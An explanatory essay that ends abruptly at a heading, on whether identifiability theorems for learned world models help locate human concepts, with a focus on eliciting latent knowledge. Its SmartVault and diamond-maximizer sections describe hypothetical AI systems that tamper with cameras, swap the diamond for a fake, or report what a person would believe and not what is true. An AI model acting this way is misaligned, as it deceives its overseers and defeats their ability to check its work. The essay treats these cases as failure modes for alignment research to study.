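# Does recovering the true factors behind the data locate the concept a person means in an AI world model?

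## Hidden factors, world models and the concept a person means

Many AI systems contain a world model, the part that represents the system's surroundings and predicts what its sensors will pick up. Identifiability theory, a branch of statistics and machine learning, studies when a system given only observations is guaranteed to recover the hidden variables that produced them. Ontology identification is the AI safety problem of finding whatever in an AI's world model corresponds to a person's concept, such as "diamond". (An ontology here is the set of objects, properties and categories with which a mind or model describes the world.) A closely related problem, eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), is how to train an AI to report honestly what it knows, including facts that people cannot check.

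These problems share a cause, which is that two models can agree on every prediction and still have entirely different internal structures. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) traces this point to the philosopher W. V. Quine. Even if a theorem guaranteed that a model's internal structure matched the world, a person might still not know where in the model to find the diamond.

### The generative picture

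Identifiability theory starts from an account of where data come from. The world has a state z, a list of numbers z₁, …, z_d that nobody observes directly. Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero (2026), in *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?*, give position, velocity, colour and lighting as examples. These are the true factors. An unknown process f turns them into an observation x:

x = f(z)

For example, f could be the rendering of a three-dimensional scene into an image, or the physics that leads from a machine's state to its sensor readings. The brightness of one pixel may depend on the lamp, the cup's colour and the cup's position, so f mixes the factors together. A neural network g takes x and computes the learned variables ẑ = g(x). Ideally, g would undo f, and ẑ would equal z.

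Good prediction does not guarantee this. Zheng, Klindt and colleagues (2026), in *DSReg*, describe a household robot that has to slide a cup to the left while a nearby knife stays put. Let z₁ be the position of the cup and z₂ that of the knife, both measured from left to right, and suppose that training has produced these two learned variables:

a = (z₁ + z₂)/√2 and b = (z₁ − z₂)/√2

The network has lost no information, because a and b together determine both positions. It can therefore predict the scene as well as a model that represents the two objects separately. But a controller that lowers a by one unit and leaves b unchanged moves both the cup and the knife about 0.71 units to the left. If the two positions are independent and follow the same bell curve centred on zero, then a and b are also independent and follow that curve, so their distribution doesn't reveal the mixing.

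Identifiability means that all models that fit the data perfectly have the same hidden variables, up to a stated ambiguity. The survey *From Identifiable Causal Representations to Controllable Counterfactual Generation* (2023) explains that with an identifiable model, engineers get the same solution every time they train the network, apart from tolerable differences such as the order of the variables. *From Generalist to Specialist Representation* (2026) points out that without identifiability, even infinite data and computation cannot guarantee that the learned variables reflect the real ones.

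*Who Guards the Guardians?* (2026) defines identification formally, relative to a class of transformations that turn one list of d numbers into another. The network identifies the factors up to that class if the composite g∘f, which maps the true factors to the learned variables, belongs to the class. The class is the residual ambiguity, the set of changes to the hidden variables that the data cannot rule out, and the value of a result depends heavily on its size. If the class contains only reorderings and rescalings of single factors, each learned variable depends on one true factor, and researchers call the representation disentangled. If it also contains rotations, the pair a and b counts as a success.

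Klindt and colleagues stress that any such guarantee is a claim about both the world and the learner. A theorem assumes something about how the factors behave and something about the training objective, and the guarantee can fail if either assumption is false.

*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) treats the "true" factors, or ground-truth variables, as formal reference points with no privileged existence. They are useful for specifying which distinctions an observer could recover from a given kind of data. On that reading, identifiability gives a class of equivalent structures, "not a unique ontology of concepts". Whether or not the true factors have privileged existence, the definition makes no reference to a person, only to a world, a network and a class of transformations.

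### The diamond maximizer

Ontology identification starts with a person who has a concept in mind. The standard example comes from *Ontology identification problem*, an entry in Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment. Someone wants to write a program that, given unlimited computing power, turns as much of the universe as possible into diamond. The entry uses diamond because, unlike happiness, it seems easy to define. The amount of diamond is the number of carbon atoms with covalent bonds to four other carbon atoms, so any remaining difficulty cannot come from the complexity of human values.

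The entry builds on AIXI, a theoretical agent that considers every computable hypothesis about how its actions lead to its sensations. Each hypothesis is a program that takes actions as input and outputs predicted sensor readings. AIXI gives more weight to programs that have predicted well. If the agent has a webcam, the programmer understands the output of these programs, since it has to match the bits the webcam sends, but the rest of each program is opaque. The best program may contain a model of the room accurate to the atom, but there is no general rule for working out how many diamonds an arbitrary predictive program represents.

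Arbital gives an extreme example in which a program predicts the webcam well by simulating a large universe, locating a superintelligent civilisation that evolves there, and motivating that civilisation to do the predicting. To count diamonds, a programmer would have to find the civilisation, decode its thoughts, look for a concept resembling "diamond", and hope that the civilisation had already worked out how many diamonds exist outside the simulation.

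Relying instead on the part of the program that people do understand also fails, because an agent that maximizes pictures of diamonds can succeed by taking control of its own webcam and feeding it pictures of diamonds.

An engineer would probably try a more direct approach, which the companion tutorial *ontology identification* considers. The programmer shows the AI graphite, buckytubes (another form of carbon) and a diamond, and notes which parts of the model become active. This might work until the AI revises its internal representation to save computation, leaving the programmer with unlabelled ones and zeroes again. The tutorial calls this the difficulty of binding a goal to an unknown map.

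It separates that from the difficulty of an unknown territory, where it is uncertain what diamonds are made of. Suppose the programmers force every hypothesis into a fixed format of classical atoms in which type 6 means carbon. They then know where to look for diamond, and they count the type-6 objects bonded to exactly four other type-6 objects. But the real universe is nuclear and quantum-mechanical. Among hypotheses built from classical atoms, the simplest one that fits quantum experiments is probably an enormous computer, itself made of classical atoms, that simulates quantum physics and sends the results to the webcam. The agent would then try to increase the amount of diamond in the imagined universe around that computer and ignore the carbon in ours.

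According to Arbital, trouble with the unknown map will probably arise earlier in practice, because an AI is likely to find a more efficient way of representing diamonds long before it discovers new physics.

### The SmartVault

In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report for the Alignment Research Center (ARC), Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) put the diamond in a building called the SmartVault. An AI operates the building's vast array of sensors and actuators to keep thieves away. The owner watches the room through a camera but cannot follow most of what the actuators do.

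The system's predictor takes the camera footage so far and a candidate sequence of actions, and outputs what the camera will show if the vault carries them out. People judge whether the predicted footage looks good, another model learns to predict those judgements, and the system searches for actions that score well. Some high-scoring plans keep the diamond on its pedestal, but others replace it with a fake or tamper with the camera, and all of them look fine to a person watching the footage. The owner could install more cameras, but Christiano and colleagues do not want safety to depend on adding ever more sensors to guard the diamond from the AI that is supposed to protect it.

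They hope to use the predictor's internal state. A predictor that correctly forecasts the footage after a break-in must somehow reflect the break-in among its variables, and in this loose sense it "knows" about the theft. So they add a reporter, a second output that shares the predictor's internal computation and answers questions such as whether the diamond is still on the pedestal. People can train the reporter on simple scenarios where they are confident of the answer. The difficulty is that it may not answer honestly in scenarios too complicated for people to judge.

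To see how it might fail, they imagine that the predictor and the person each reason with a Bayes net, a network of variables with arrows showing which depends on which. The two nets can have different variables. The person's net may have one variable for the diamond's location, with values like "inside the SmartVault", "inside a robber's pack" and "out of the country". The predictor's net may have a separate variable for every point (x, y, z) in space, whose value is whatever occupies that point. A simple loop can then translate between them by going through the points to find the diamond and setting the person's variable to the value that covers that location.

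A reporter that works like this is a direct translator, which maps the predictor's variables to the concept in the question. A human simulator ignores most of those variables and uses only the footage and the actions to work out what a person would believe after seeing them.

The two reporters give identical answers on training data that people label correctly, so that data can't be used to choose between them. Where the labels are wrong, the human simulator fits them better because it reproduces the mistakes. If the vault finds a form of tampering that no person could detect, and the reporters are asked whether the diamond is still there, the direct translator answers no and the human simulator answers yes.

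Christiano and colleagues use "ontology identification" more narrowly than Arbital does. They mean the special case of ELK in which the predictor does inference in a probabilistic model that corresponds in some way to the human's, and the main challenge is to find the correspondence. A real predictor might be messier and contain, for instance, learned processes that pursue their own goals. In 2021 they did not know whether ontology identification made up 50% or 5% of the remaining difficulty in ELK. But when ARC announced the report, it described the core difficulty as learning to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's.

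### Two maps

Identifiability theory and ontology identification are both about maps between sets of variables, and the maps are different. If c stands for the human concept, meaning the distinction that a particular person draws and attaches a name to, the full chain is:

true factors z → learned variables ẑ → human concept c

The arrow from z to ẑ is the composite g∘f, which we can call the recovery map. Identifiability theorems constrain this map. The arrow from ẑ to c is the translation map, which the builder of the diamond maximizer lacks and the direct translator computes.

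*The Pointers Problem*, an essay on human values, states the translation question in general form: which functions of which variables in another world model, if any, correspond to the variables in a person's own? Some of the person's variables may have no counterpart. For example, a person can care whether ghosts are happy, but quite possibly nothing in the world, or in an accurate model of it, corresponds to a ghost's happiness.

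An earlier paper, *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011), formalized a translation map for an agent that replaces its old model O₀ with a new model O₁. The agent's goal is a function U that assigns a number to each state in O₀. Given a function φ from states of O₁ to states of O₀, the composite U∘φ assigns a number to each state in O₁, so the agent can apply its goal in the new model. The difficulty is choosing φ, and the paper proposes doing this from the structure of the two models, ignoring the labels on their states, so that both make similar predictions about sensory data.

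Marconato, Passerini and Teso (2023), in *Interpretability is in the Mind of the Beholder*, put the true factors, the machine's representation and the human's concepts into a single diagram. They deliberately keep the concepts separate from the factors. A colour-blind observer may miss a difference in wavelength that helped cause the image. Most people who look at a ripe apple think of its redness and know nothing about the biology that made it look ripe.

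The cup and the knife show how much the two maps can differ. The concept "the cup is to the left of the knife" holds exactly when z₁ is smaller than z₂, or equivalently when b is negative. The mixed representation therefore captures this concept in a single variable, while someone using the disentangled one has to think of comparing two. For the concept "where the cup is", the disentangled representation has the advantage.

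A correct translation map exists if the concept c depends only on the true factors z, so that c = k(z) for some function k, and the recovery map is invertible. Inverting the recovery map and then applying k gives c from the learned variables. But nobody has written down k for "diamond", let alone for "person", and a theorem fixes the recovery map only up to its residual ambiguity. The owner of the SmartVault still needs a way to distinguish the right function from all the others, including the one that the human simulator computes.

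Few texts argue the question in these terms, but the literature suggests four answers. The most hopeful is that people already understand some of the true factors, so once a network has separated them, finding a concept is mostly a matter of matching names to variables. Marconato and colleagues report that the 2022 work behind GlanceNets, an image model built around readable concepts, made this assumption. Their 2023 paper, like the ELK report, supports a more cautious answer, that even perfectly recovered factors still have to be translated into a particular person's terms. Other researchers would apply the identifiability theorems to the human concepts themselves and give up on recovering every factor. Finally, Wentworth and Lorell look for conditions under which one mind's hidden variable must be a function of another's, whatever the internal structure of the other's model, so that a translation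 must exist for concepts meeting those conditions.

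## What the recovery theorems guarantee, and up to what

All four answers depend on how tightly a theorem can pin down the recovery map from true factors to learned variables.

A statistical model is a family of probability distributions P_θ over possible data, one for each setting θ of the model's parameters. Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti (2023), in *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models*, define the model as identifiable if

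P_θ₁ = P_θ₂ implies θ₁ = θ₂

A model is identifiable if no two different settings of its parameters give the same distribution of data. A simulated coin can fail this requirement. Suppose a computer draws a hidden number from a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and reports heads if the number is positive. The chance of heads depends only on the ratio μ/σ, so it is the same for μ = 1, σ = 2 as for μ = 2, σ = 4, and we can't tell these settings apart from any number of tosses.

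When the model has hidden factors, θ consists of the mixing function f and the distribution of z. Suppose that f is invertible and that a rival model, with an invertible mixing function f̃ and its own hidden variables, produces exactly the same distribution of observations. The factors are identifiable up to a class T of transformations if this always implies

f̃⁻¹ ∘ f ∈ T

A network that has learned the rival model computes g = f̃⁻¹. The composite is therefore the recovery map g∘f, and T is its residual ambiguity. The definition assumes a perfect fit to unlimited data, so how closely a large trained network approaches the guarantee has to be measured.

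### Rotated Gaussian factors

A short calculation shows why the data cannot rule out the mixed variables a and b for the cup and the knife. If the positions z₁ and z₂ are independent standard Gaussian variables, their joint density is

p(z₁, z₂) = (1/2π) exp(−(z₁² + z₂²)/2)

This depends only on the distance of the point (z₁, z₂) from the origin. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees and flipping one of them gives a = (z₁ + z₂)/√2 and b = (z₁ − z₂)/√2. When we square and add these, the cross terms cancel:

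a² + b² = z₁² + z₂²

A rotation also leaves areas unchanged, so the pair (a, b) has the same density as (z₁, z₂). A different model can use a and b as its hidden variables, undo the rotation inside its mixing function, and produce the same images with the same frequencies. The same is true for any other rotation angle.

Statisticians have known this problem for decades from factor analysis, where the mixing is linear, x = Az. Hyvärinen and colleagues explain it with a counting argument. A Gaussian distribution is fully determined by its means and covariances, and n observed variables have only about n²/2 distinct covariances, too few to fix the n² entries of the matrix A.

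For linear mixing, this problem can be solved by assuming that the factors are not Gaussian. If z₁ and z₂ are each spread evenly between −1 and 1, the points fill a square, and the 45-degree rotation turns it into a diamond. At the right-hand corner of the diamond, a is at its largest and b must be zero, so a and b are no longer independent and the rotation can be detected from the data. A sum of independent variables is generally closer to a Gaussian than its parts are, so independent component analysis (ICA) looks for the combinations of the observations that are least Gaussian. It recovers the factors up to their order, scale and sign.

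### Why nonlinear mixing is worse

Real images are not linear functions of positions and colours. When f can be any smooth invertible function, assuming that the factors are independent is no longer enough to identify them, whatever their distributions. Georges Darmois gave the construction behind this result in 1952.

Suppose the two observed variables are the age and height of a child. Replace the height by the child's percentile among children of the same age. At every age the percentiles are spread evenly from 0 to 100, so the percentile is independent of age. In general, for any x₁ and x₂, the new variable

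u = P(X₂ < x₂ | X₁ = x₁)

is independent of x₁. But nothing forces us to start from age. We could first combine age and height into some arbitrary quantity and then compute the child's height percentile among children with the same value of that quantity. This also gives two independent variables. We can then stretch each one until it has whatever distribution the true factors have. The result passes every test of independence and of distribution, and its variables may still be arbitrary mixtures of the factors.

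Gaussian factors allow an especially neat version, which Klindt and colleagues use as a test case. It rotates every point (z₁, z₂) about the origin by an angle proportional to the point's distance from the origin. This twists the cloud into a spiral without changing its density. Many deep generative models, including variational autoencoders, combine Gaussian factors with an unrestricted nonlinear mixing function, so they have both this problem and the older one of rotation.

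The impossibility result assumes that the observations are independent draws from one fixed distribution. Researchers have made recovery possible by using data with more structure or by restricting f.

### Time structure and side information

Suppose the data come in known segments, such as different hours of the day, and the distribution of each factor changes from segment to segment while the mixing function stays the same. Hyvärinen and colleagues sketch a proof for factors whose log density in segment τ has the form

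log p_τ(zᵢ) = bᵢ(zᵢ) + λ_τ,ᵢ qᵢ(zᵢ)

The functions bᵢ and qᵢ are fixed, and only the weights λ change. If q is the square, for example, changing λ makes the cup's position more or less spread out.

The log density of an image is the sum of these terms over the factors, plus a term for how much the inverse of f stretches space at that image. The stretching term is the main obstacle in nonlinear problems, because f is unknown. But it is the same in every segment, and so are the bᵢ, so subtracting the log density in segment 0 from that in segment τ removes them all. If two models fit the same data, what remains is

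Σᵢ (λ_τ,ᵢ − λ₀,ᵢ) qᵢ(zᵢ) = Σᵢ (λ̃_τ,ᵢ − λ̃₀,ᵢ) q̃ᵢ(ẑᵢ)

Each segment gives one such equation. If there are more segments than factors and the weights vary enough, solving the system shows that the quantities q̃ᵢ(ẑᵢ) are linear combinations of the quantities qᵢ(zᵢ). The remaining problem is linear, so ordinary ICA can solve it, provided that the factors are also independent over the data as a whole.

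The theorems don't determine the order of the factors, and they recover only a function of each factor. That function may not be invertible. In the simplest models it is the square, so a cup ten centimetres left of centre gets the same value as one ten centimetres right of centre.

The segment number can be any observed variable that shifts the distributions, such as the patient in a medical study or the country in an international one. A time series can help even without segments. If the factors are independent, the cup's position now is also independent of the knife's position one second ago, two seconds ago and at every other delay, and each delay adds a constraint that a wrong mixture would have to satisfy. With enough dependence over time and enough departure from Gaussianity, these constraints are enough to recover every factor up to order and a monotonic rescaling.

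### Interventions on the factors

Factors are often not independent. For example, a table's position affects the position of a cup standing on it. *Nonparametric Identifiability of Causal Representations from Unknown Interventions* (von Kügelgen, Besserve and colleagues, 2023) allows factors to cause one another. It places no restrictions on the causal mechanisms and requires only that the mixing function be smooth and invertible. However, it needs several datasets from the same world, each with an intervention on a single factor. The interventions must be perfect, which means that they cut off all influence from the factor's causes, as when a person puts the cup at a random place regardless of where the table is. The learner knows how many factors there are, but not which factor each intervention affected.

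The proof again removes the unknown stretching of space by comparing datasets. It divides the density of the data in which someone has moved the table at random by the density of the ordinary data. The cup's mechanism and the stretching term appear in both and cancel, which leaves p̃₁(v₁)/p₁(v₁), a function of the table's position v₁ alone. In a rival model in which the intervention acts on the first variable, ẑ₁, the same ratio depends only on ẑ₁. If the ratio changes strictly with v₁, then v₁ must be a function of ẑ₁ alone. A further argument, using the data from the intervention on the cup, shows that the cup's position v₂ is a function of the rival model's second variable, ẑ₂, alone.

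A rival model might instead represent the intervention on the table as one on its variable for the cup. For two factors, von Kügelgen and colleagues rule this out by assuming that the ordinary and intervened mechanisms are not finely tuned to each other. One ordinary dataset and one intervention on each factor are then enough. For more than two factors, they require at least two different interventions on each factor, and the learner must know which datasets come from interventions on the same factor.

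The factors can be recovered only up to a reordering that the causal graph permits and an invertible rescaling of each factor. More interventions cannot reduce this ambiguity, because each one has a counterpart on the rescaled factors that produces the same observations. Rescaling preserves the strength of the causal influence between two factors but not their units, so the representation cannot be used to predict the exact outcome of an intervention.

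The team ran small experiments on 50 generated worlds, each with two factors, linear Gaussian mechanisms and a three-layer network as the mixing function. Only the models with the correct causal graph and intervention targets recovered the factors, and in most worlds they also fitted held-out data best.

### Restrictions on the mixing function

Another approach is to forbid most mixing functions, but this can easily rule out realistic ones. By a theorem of Liouville, a smooth function in three or more dimensions that preserves all angles must belong to a small family, the Möbius transformations. If f also preserves lengths, it can only be a rotation or reflection plus a shift. The mixing is then linear, so ICA can recover non-Gaussian factors, but no camera produces images from factors this way.

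Milder restrictions concern which observations each factor affects. Hyvärinen and colleagues cite work from 2021 that limits how many observed variables a single factor can influence. A cup's position changes only some pixels, and a variable that mixes the positions of a cup and a knife changes more. This idea became important again in 2026, when theorists turned to a kind of world model that had no identifiability guarantee.

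### LeJEPA: recovery up to a rotation

A joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA, predicts a learned summary of a related observation, such as the next video frame, without reconstructing its pixels. LeJEPA is a variant whose training objective has two parts. The first, alignment, makes the learned variables of two related observations similar. A network could satisfy alignment alone by outputting the same numbers for every image, so the second part pushes the learned variables towards a standard Gaussian distribution.

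Klindt and colleagues prove what this achieves in a world of N independent standard Gaussian factors that all drift at the same rate:

z′ = ρz + √(1 − ρ²) η

Here z′ is the state behind the second observation, η is fresh Gaussian noise, and ρ, between 0 and 1, is the correlation between the two states. Let h be the recovery map g∘f. If h(z) is exactly Gaussian, the alignment loss cannot fall below 2(1 − ρ)N, and it reaches this value only when

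h(z) = Qz

for an orthogonal matrix Q, that is, a rotation or reflection. The mixing function f can be as nonlinear as we like, provided that the network can undo it.

The Hermite polynomials, the natural building blocks for functions of Gaussian variables, split a learned variable into a linear part, a quadratic part, a cubic part and so on. The part of degree k has a correlation of ρᵏ between one observation and the next. With ρ = 0.9, the correlation is 0.9 for the linear part, 0.81 for the quadratic part and about 0.73 for the cubic part. A variable with 80% of its variance in the linear part and 20% in the quadratic part therefore has a correlation of 0.882, compared with 0.9 for a purely linear variable. Since a lower alignment loss means a higher correlation, any nonlinearity raises the loss. This is why the spiral fails even though its distribution is exactly Gaussian.

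A converse theorem shows that, among worlds with independent factors, an unchanging distribution and additive noise, only Gaussian factors guarantee linear recovery. This is consistent with factor analysis, where Gaussian factors cannot be separated, because the two results concern different parts of the problem. In factor analysis the mixing is already linear, and only the rotation remains to be found. LeJEPA removes the nonlinearity, a task for which Gaussian factors are ideal, but leaves the rotation undetermined.

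The assumption that all factors drift at the same rate matters too. In an appendix, Klindt and colleagues show that the fastest factor must change less than twice as fast as the slowest. Suppose a slow factor has a correlation of 0.99 between observations and a fast one 0.9. The quadratic part of the slow factor has a correlation of 0.99², or about 0.98, so alignment favours it over the fast factor. In their experiments with unequal rates, the network learned a quadratic function of the slow factor instead of the fast factor, so someone who later searched that network for the fast factor would be looking for something it had not learned.

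Small failures of training do less damage. Let δ be the excess alignment loss, let ε measure how far the learned variables are from being uncorrelated with unit variance, and set D = δ/(2ρ(1 − ρ)). Then some orthogonal Q satisfies

E‖h(z) − Qz‖² ≤ D + (ε + D)²

With ρ = 0.9, δ = 0.018 and ε = 0, D is 0.1 and the total squared error over all the variables is at most 0.11.

The unknown rotation does not affect planning if the cost of a plan depends only on quantities that rotations preserve, such as the distance between the current state and a goal state. Planning with the learned variables then gives the same actions as planning with the true factors. But rotations do not preserve a cost that depends only on the knife's position, so an engineer would have to know Q to write that cost in terms of the learned variables.

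Klindt and colleagues tested the theory by training networks on data generated from known factors. Their main measure is R², the share of the factors' variance explained by the best linear readout of the learned variables. With a nonlinear mixing function and up to 2,048 factors, LeJEPA scored above 0.999, while a linear readout of the raw observations scored 0.73 to 0.78. At 4,096 factors, LeJEPA's score fell to 0.66, but increasing the batch size from 256 to 1,024 examples brought it back to 0.999.

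They also trained on images of a simulated robot arm with two joints. When they drew the joint angles from the Gaussian process that the theorem assumes, R² reached 0.95. When a trained policy controlled the same arm, filmed by the same camera, the true angles linearly explained at most half of the variance in the learned variables. A goal-directed policy keeps the arm in a narrow, non-Gaussian range of positions and moves the two joints at different rates, and most data from working robots will share these features.

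Two further tests covered cases that the theorem does not. In the first, there were eight true factors and fewer than eight learned variables. The network kept some directions in the space of factors nearly intact and lost the rest. The second test used photographs, whose true factors are unknown. The team trained linear readouts to predict nine factors that annotators had labelled. LeJEPA averaged 67.7% balanced accuracy, compared with 58.9% for DINO, another self-supervised method trained on the same images. LeJEPA's result is still far from the near-perfect recovery in the synthetic worlds.

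### Removing the rotation

After LeJEPA, a robot may still have the mixtures a and b, and separating them requires information from something other than their distribution. Zheng and colleagues' method, DSReg, gets that information from the pattern of effects on the observations.

The footprint of a factor is the set of observed variables it affects. Suppose the cup affects pixels 1 to 3 and the knife affects pixels 3 to 5. Each factor affects three pixels, which makes six dependencies in total. The mixtures a and b each affect all five pixels, which makes ten. DSReg searches the rotations for the one with the fewest dependencies.

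The theorem needs two assumptions beyond those of LeJEPA. The first is that no two factors have the same footprint. If the cup and the knife affected exactly the same three pixels, there would be six dependencies whether the two factors were mixed or not, so the count could not be used to separate them. Footprints may still overlap, and one may contain another. A lamp that affects all five pixels and a cup that affects three of them have eight dependencies when separate and ten when mixed. Earlier theorems of this type excluded nested footprints, although lighting affects nearly everything in a scene.

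The second assumption is that effects do not cancel. A sensor that reports exactly z₁ − z₂ violates it, because it depends on both positions but on only one of the mixtures, b. Rotating the variables then removes a dependency, so the search may select the wrong answer. When both assumptions hold, the minimum recovers every factor up to order and sign.

In practice, Zheng and colleagues leave the trained network unchanged. They pick points in its representation, estimate by regression how the observations vary around each point, and choose the rotation that minimizes the sum of the absolute effects. They use this sum instead of the number of dependencies because it is easier to minimize, though in principle the two can lead to different rotations.

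On synthetic data with nested footprints, DSReg recovered the individual factors almost perfectly, while standard methods that use only the distribution of the learned variables failed. When two factors had identical footprints, DSReg found the plane they span but could not separate them within it, as the theory predicts. On networks trained from pixels, it did as well as a rotation fitted with the true factors as labels. It also helped in six tests, including image editing and control, in which a module could use only a few learned variables. Recovery was weaker on dSprites, a dataset of simple shapes that only partly met LeJEPA's assumptions. All of these worlds were simulated or rendered, and nobody has yet tried DSReg on a physical robot.

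Liu, Huang and Shi (2026), in *I Act Therefore I Am*, use the robot's own actions instead. Their factors do not have to be Gaussian. Each factor's next value depends on the previous values of some factors, the action and independent noise, and the learner observes the action. Actions play the role that segments played for time series. If different actions change the factors' behaviour in sufficiently different ways, the learned variables match the factors up to order and an invertible rescaling.

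"Sufficiently different" is a strong condition. With d factors, the theorem requires 2d + 1 actions, so five for the cup and the knife. The condition concerns how each action changes the first and second derivatives of every factor's log density. In A-JEPA, the Gaussian version that Liu and colleagues implement, the second derivative depends only on the amount of noise, so the actions have to change how unpredictable each factor is as well as where it tends to go. A robot whose actions shifted objects without affecting the noise would not meet the condition. Recovery was worse in simulations that left out either kind of change.

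The researchers measure recovery by matching each learned variable with one true factor and averaging the strengths of the correlations. A score of 1 means perfect one-to-one recovery. In simulations, the score rose from 0.86 with five different actions to 0.96 with fifty. When the researchers hid some of the observed variables, so that the observations no longer determined the state, the score fell from 0.96 to as low as 0.53.

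A-JEPA also beat two other JEPA models on this score in four simulated control environments. In one environment, a nonlinear readout recovered the true state from the learned variables of PLDM, one of the two, with an R² of 0.989. But PLDM's one-to-one score was only 0.485, so it had kept the information but mixed the factors.

The following table compares the theorems that aim to recover all the factors. (Others target only a few chosen concepts.)

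| Setting | Main assumptions | Residual ambiguity |
|---|---|---|
| Linear mixing, Gaussian factors | Independent factors with equal variance | Any rotation or reflection |
| Linear mixing, non-Gaussian factors (ICA) | Independent factors | Order, scale and sign |
| Unrestricted nonlinear mixing | Independent factors, independent samples | Arbitrary nonlinear mixtures |
| Known segments or other side information | Independent factors whose distributions vary enough between segments | Order, and a function of each factor that may not be invertible |
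| Time series | Independent factors with enough time dependence and non-Gaussianity | Order and monotonic rescaling |
| Interventions (von Kügelgen and colleagues) | Perfect interventions on every single factor, known number of factors | Order, within the causal graph, and invertible rescaling |
| LeJEPA (Klindt and colleagues) | Independent Gaussian factors that drift at the same rate | Any rotation or reflection |
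| LeJEPA with DSReg (Zheng and colleagues) | As for LeJEPA, plus distinct footprints and no cancellation | Order and sign |
| A-JEPA (Liu and colleagues) | Observed actions that change every factor's behaviour in varied ways | Order and invertible rescaling |

No entry in the table mentions a person or a word. DSReg leaves only the order and sign of the variables undetermined. Even then, the robot has one variable for the cup and another for the knife, but the theorem doesn't establish which is which or whether a larger number means left or right.

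## The view that recovering the factors makes the concept easy to find

The most hopeful answer is that once a network's variables match the true factors, very little work remains. It rests on four premises:

1. A sufficiently capable agent must have learned the true causal structure of its environment. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, and Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved versions of this.
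2. People can recover that structure as separate variables. Zheng and colleagues proved this for networks that meet LeJEPA's assumptions and their own.
3. People already understand some of the true factors. Marconato, Passerini and Teso (2022), in *GlanceNets*, assume this explicitly.
4. Finding a concept then means matching its name to a recovered variable, which takes few labelled examples. Fokkema, van Erven and Magliacane (2025), in *Sample-efficient Learning of Concepts with Theoretical Guarantees*, proved this for concepts that are themselves true factors.

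If all of this holds, the owner of the SmartVault can find the variable for the diamond's location and read it, whatever the camera shows. Reading that variable is direct translation, so recovering the factors would solve ELK for every concept that is a true factor.

None of these works draws that conclusion, and the argument is a reconstruction from their parts. Richens and colleagues come closest. They cite the ELK report on the difficulty of auditing an agent that knows more about its environment than its supervisor does, and offer a solution: their guarantee that people can extract an accurate world model from any sufficiently capable agent. Richens and Everitt write that, given a capable and robust controller, "we can always extract an interpretable causal model of the system". Their theorem supports the claim that people can extract a causal model, but the claim that the model is interpretable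 needs a separate argument.

### What a capable agent must have learned

Richens and Everitt infer an agent's causal knowledge from the way its choices change. Suppose an agent must report each night, without seeing the vault, whether the diamond is safe or stolen, and scores a point for a correct report. Let p be the chance of theft, which we don't know. We tell the agent that with probability q someone will remove the diamond whatever else happens. The chance that it is gone is now

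q + (1 − q)p

An optimal agent switches its report from "safe" to "stolen" when this probability passes one half. If we raise q and the agent switches at q = 0.375, p must be 0.2.

Next we jam the door lock open and repeat the test. The agent now reports "stolen" from the start, so we instead tell it that someone will put the diamond back with probability r. If it switches to "safe" at r = 1/6, the chance of theft with a jammed lock must be 0.6. We have learned from the reports alone that the lock affects the chance of theft, and by how much.

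The theorem generalizes this procedure. For almost all decision problems that meet its conditions, the optimal choices determine the causal graph and the joint distribution of all the variables that influence the score, including variables the agent cannot observe. The conditions are strong:

- The agent must choose optimally under every mixture of local interventions. A local intervention changes a variable by a rule that ignores all the others, such as moving the cup ten centimetres to the left.
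- The agent's decision must not affect the part of the environment that determines its score. Classification meets this condition, but a robot that moves objects does not. Richens and Everitt expect that the result extends to such cases.
- The best choice must differ between at least two possible environments.

"Almost all" excludes finely tuned cases, such as one in which a variable changes the spread of the scores but not their average. If the agent falls slightly short of optimal, the recovered probabilities are slightly wrong, in proportion to the shortfall, and weak causal links may go undetected.

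Richens and Everitt give the example of a doctor who moves to a ward where all patients have received a new treatment. To make good decisions there without trial and error, the doctor must already know how the treatment affects diseases and how diseases produce symptoms. A medical AI with the same ability would need the same knowledge.

This procedure is difficult to use for ontology identification because it starts with named variables. We could announce the diamond's removal only because we already had a variable for the diamond, and the agent had to connect our announcement to its own model. The theorem shows that we can recover the relations between such variables from the agent's choices, but it doesn't locate the variables inside the agent.

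The 2025 theorem covers agents that act on their environment. It assumes a finite number of states, all fully observed, with at least two actions, fixed transition probabilities and a route from every state to every other. The agent receives goals made of up to n successive subgoals. On each goal, its chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best achievable chance. Its policy then determines an estimate P̂ of every transition probability P, with an error of at most

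|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

The estimate comes from the agent's choices between two goals. Suppose a push moves a cup to the next square with probability P. We let the agent choose whether to aim for the cup to move at most k times in the next 100 pushes or more than k times. A competent agent picks "more than k" when k is small and "at most k" when k is large. If it switches near k = 30, P is about 0.3.

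For P = 0.5 and an optimal agent, the bound is 0.1 when n = 51 and 0.01 when n = 5,001. An agent that succeeds half as often as an optimal one needs about twice as many subgoals for the same accuracy. By contrast, Richens and colleagues prove that an agent pursuing only immediate outcomes can be optimal without a world model.

They tested the procedure in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. At every depth, the agents failed completely on some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about them. The average error of the recovered model still fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n.

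The owner of the SmartVault cares about things the sensors may not show, and Richens and colleagues leave open what an agent must learn about hidden variables. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) addresses that question, requiring only that the agent perform well on average. When part of the state is hidden, different hidden processes can lead to the same observable behaviour, so good performance no longer determines the process, though it still requires the agent to remember certain differences.

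Suppose two histories end with the same camera image, but in one of them a thief has replaced the diamond with glass. A scratch test would leave a mark with probability 0.8 after the theft and 0.2 otherwise. An agent that remembers the difference can bet on the result and win 80% of the time. An agent whose memory is identical after both histories wins 50% of the time on average, a success rate 37.5% lower. Any agent that wins more than 50% on average must therefore have a memory that reflects the theft. But if no task depends on the difference, the agent doesn't need to remember it.

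Nayebi also proves that two agents have the same memory states, up to an invertible recoding, if they perform almost perfectly on the same tasks and remember nothing unnecessary. This recoding can be any one-to-one relabelling of the states, which is far looser than a change of order and sign. Supporters of the argument also need the recovery theorems to get separate variables, and those theorems apply to networks trained with particular objectives on particular kinds of data. A capable agent trained in some other way might contain all the right information in a form that no recovery theorem covers.

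### Factors that people already understand

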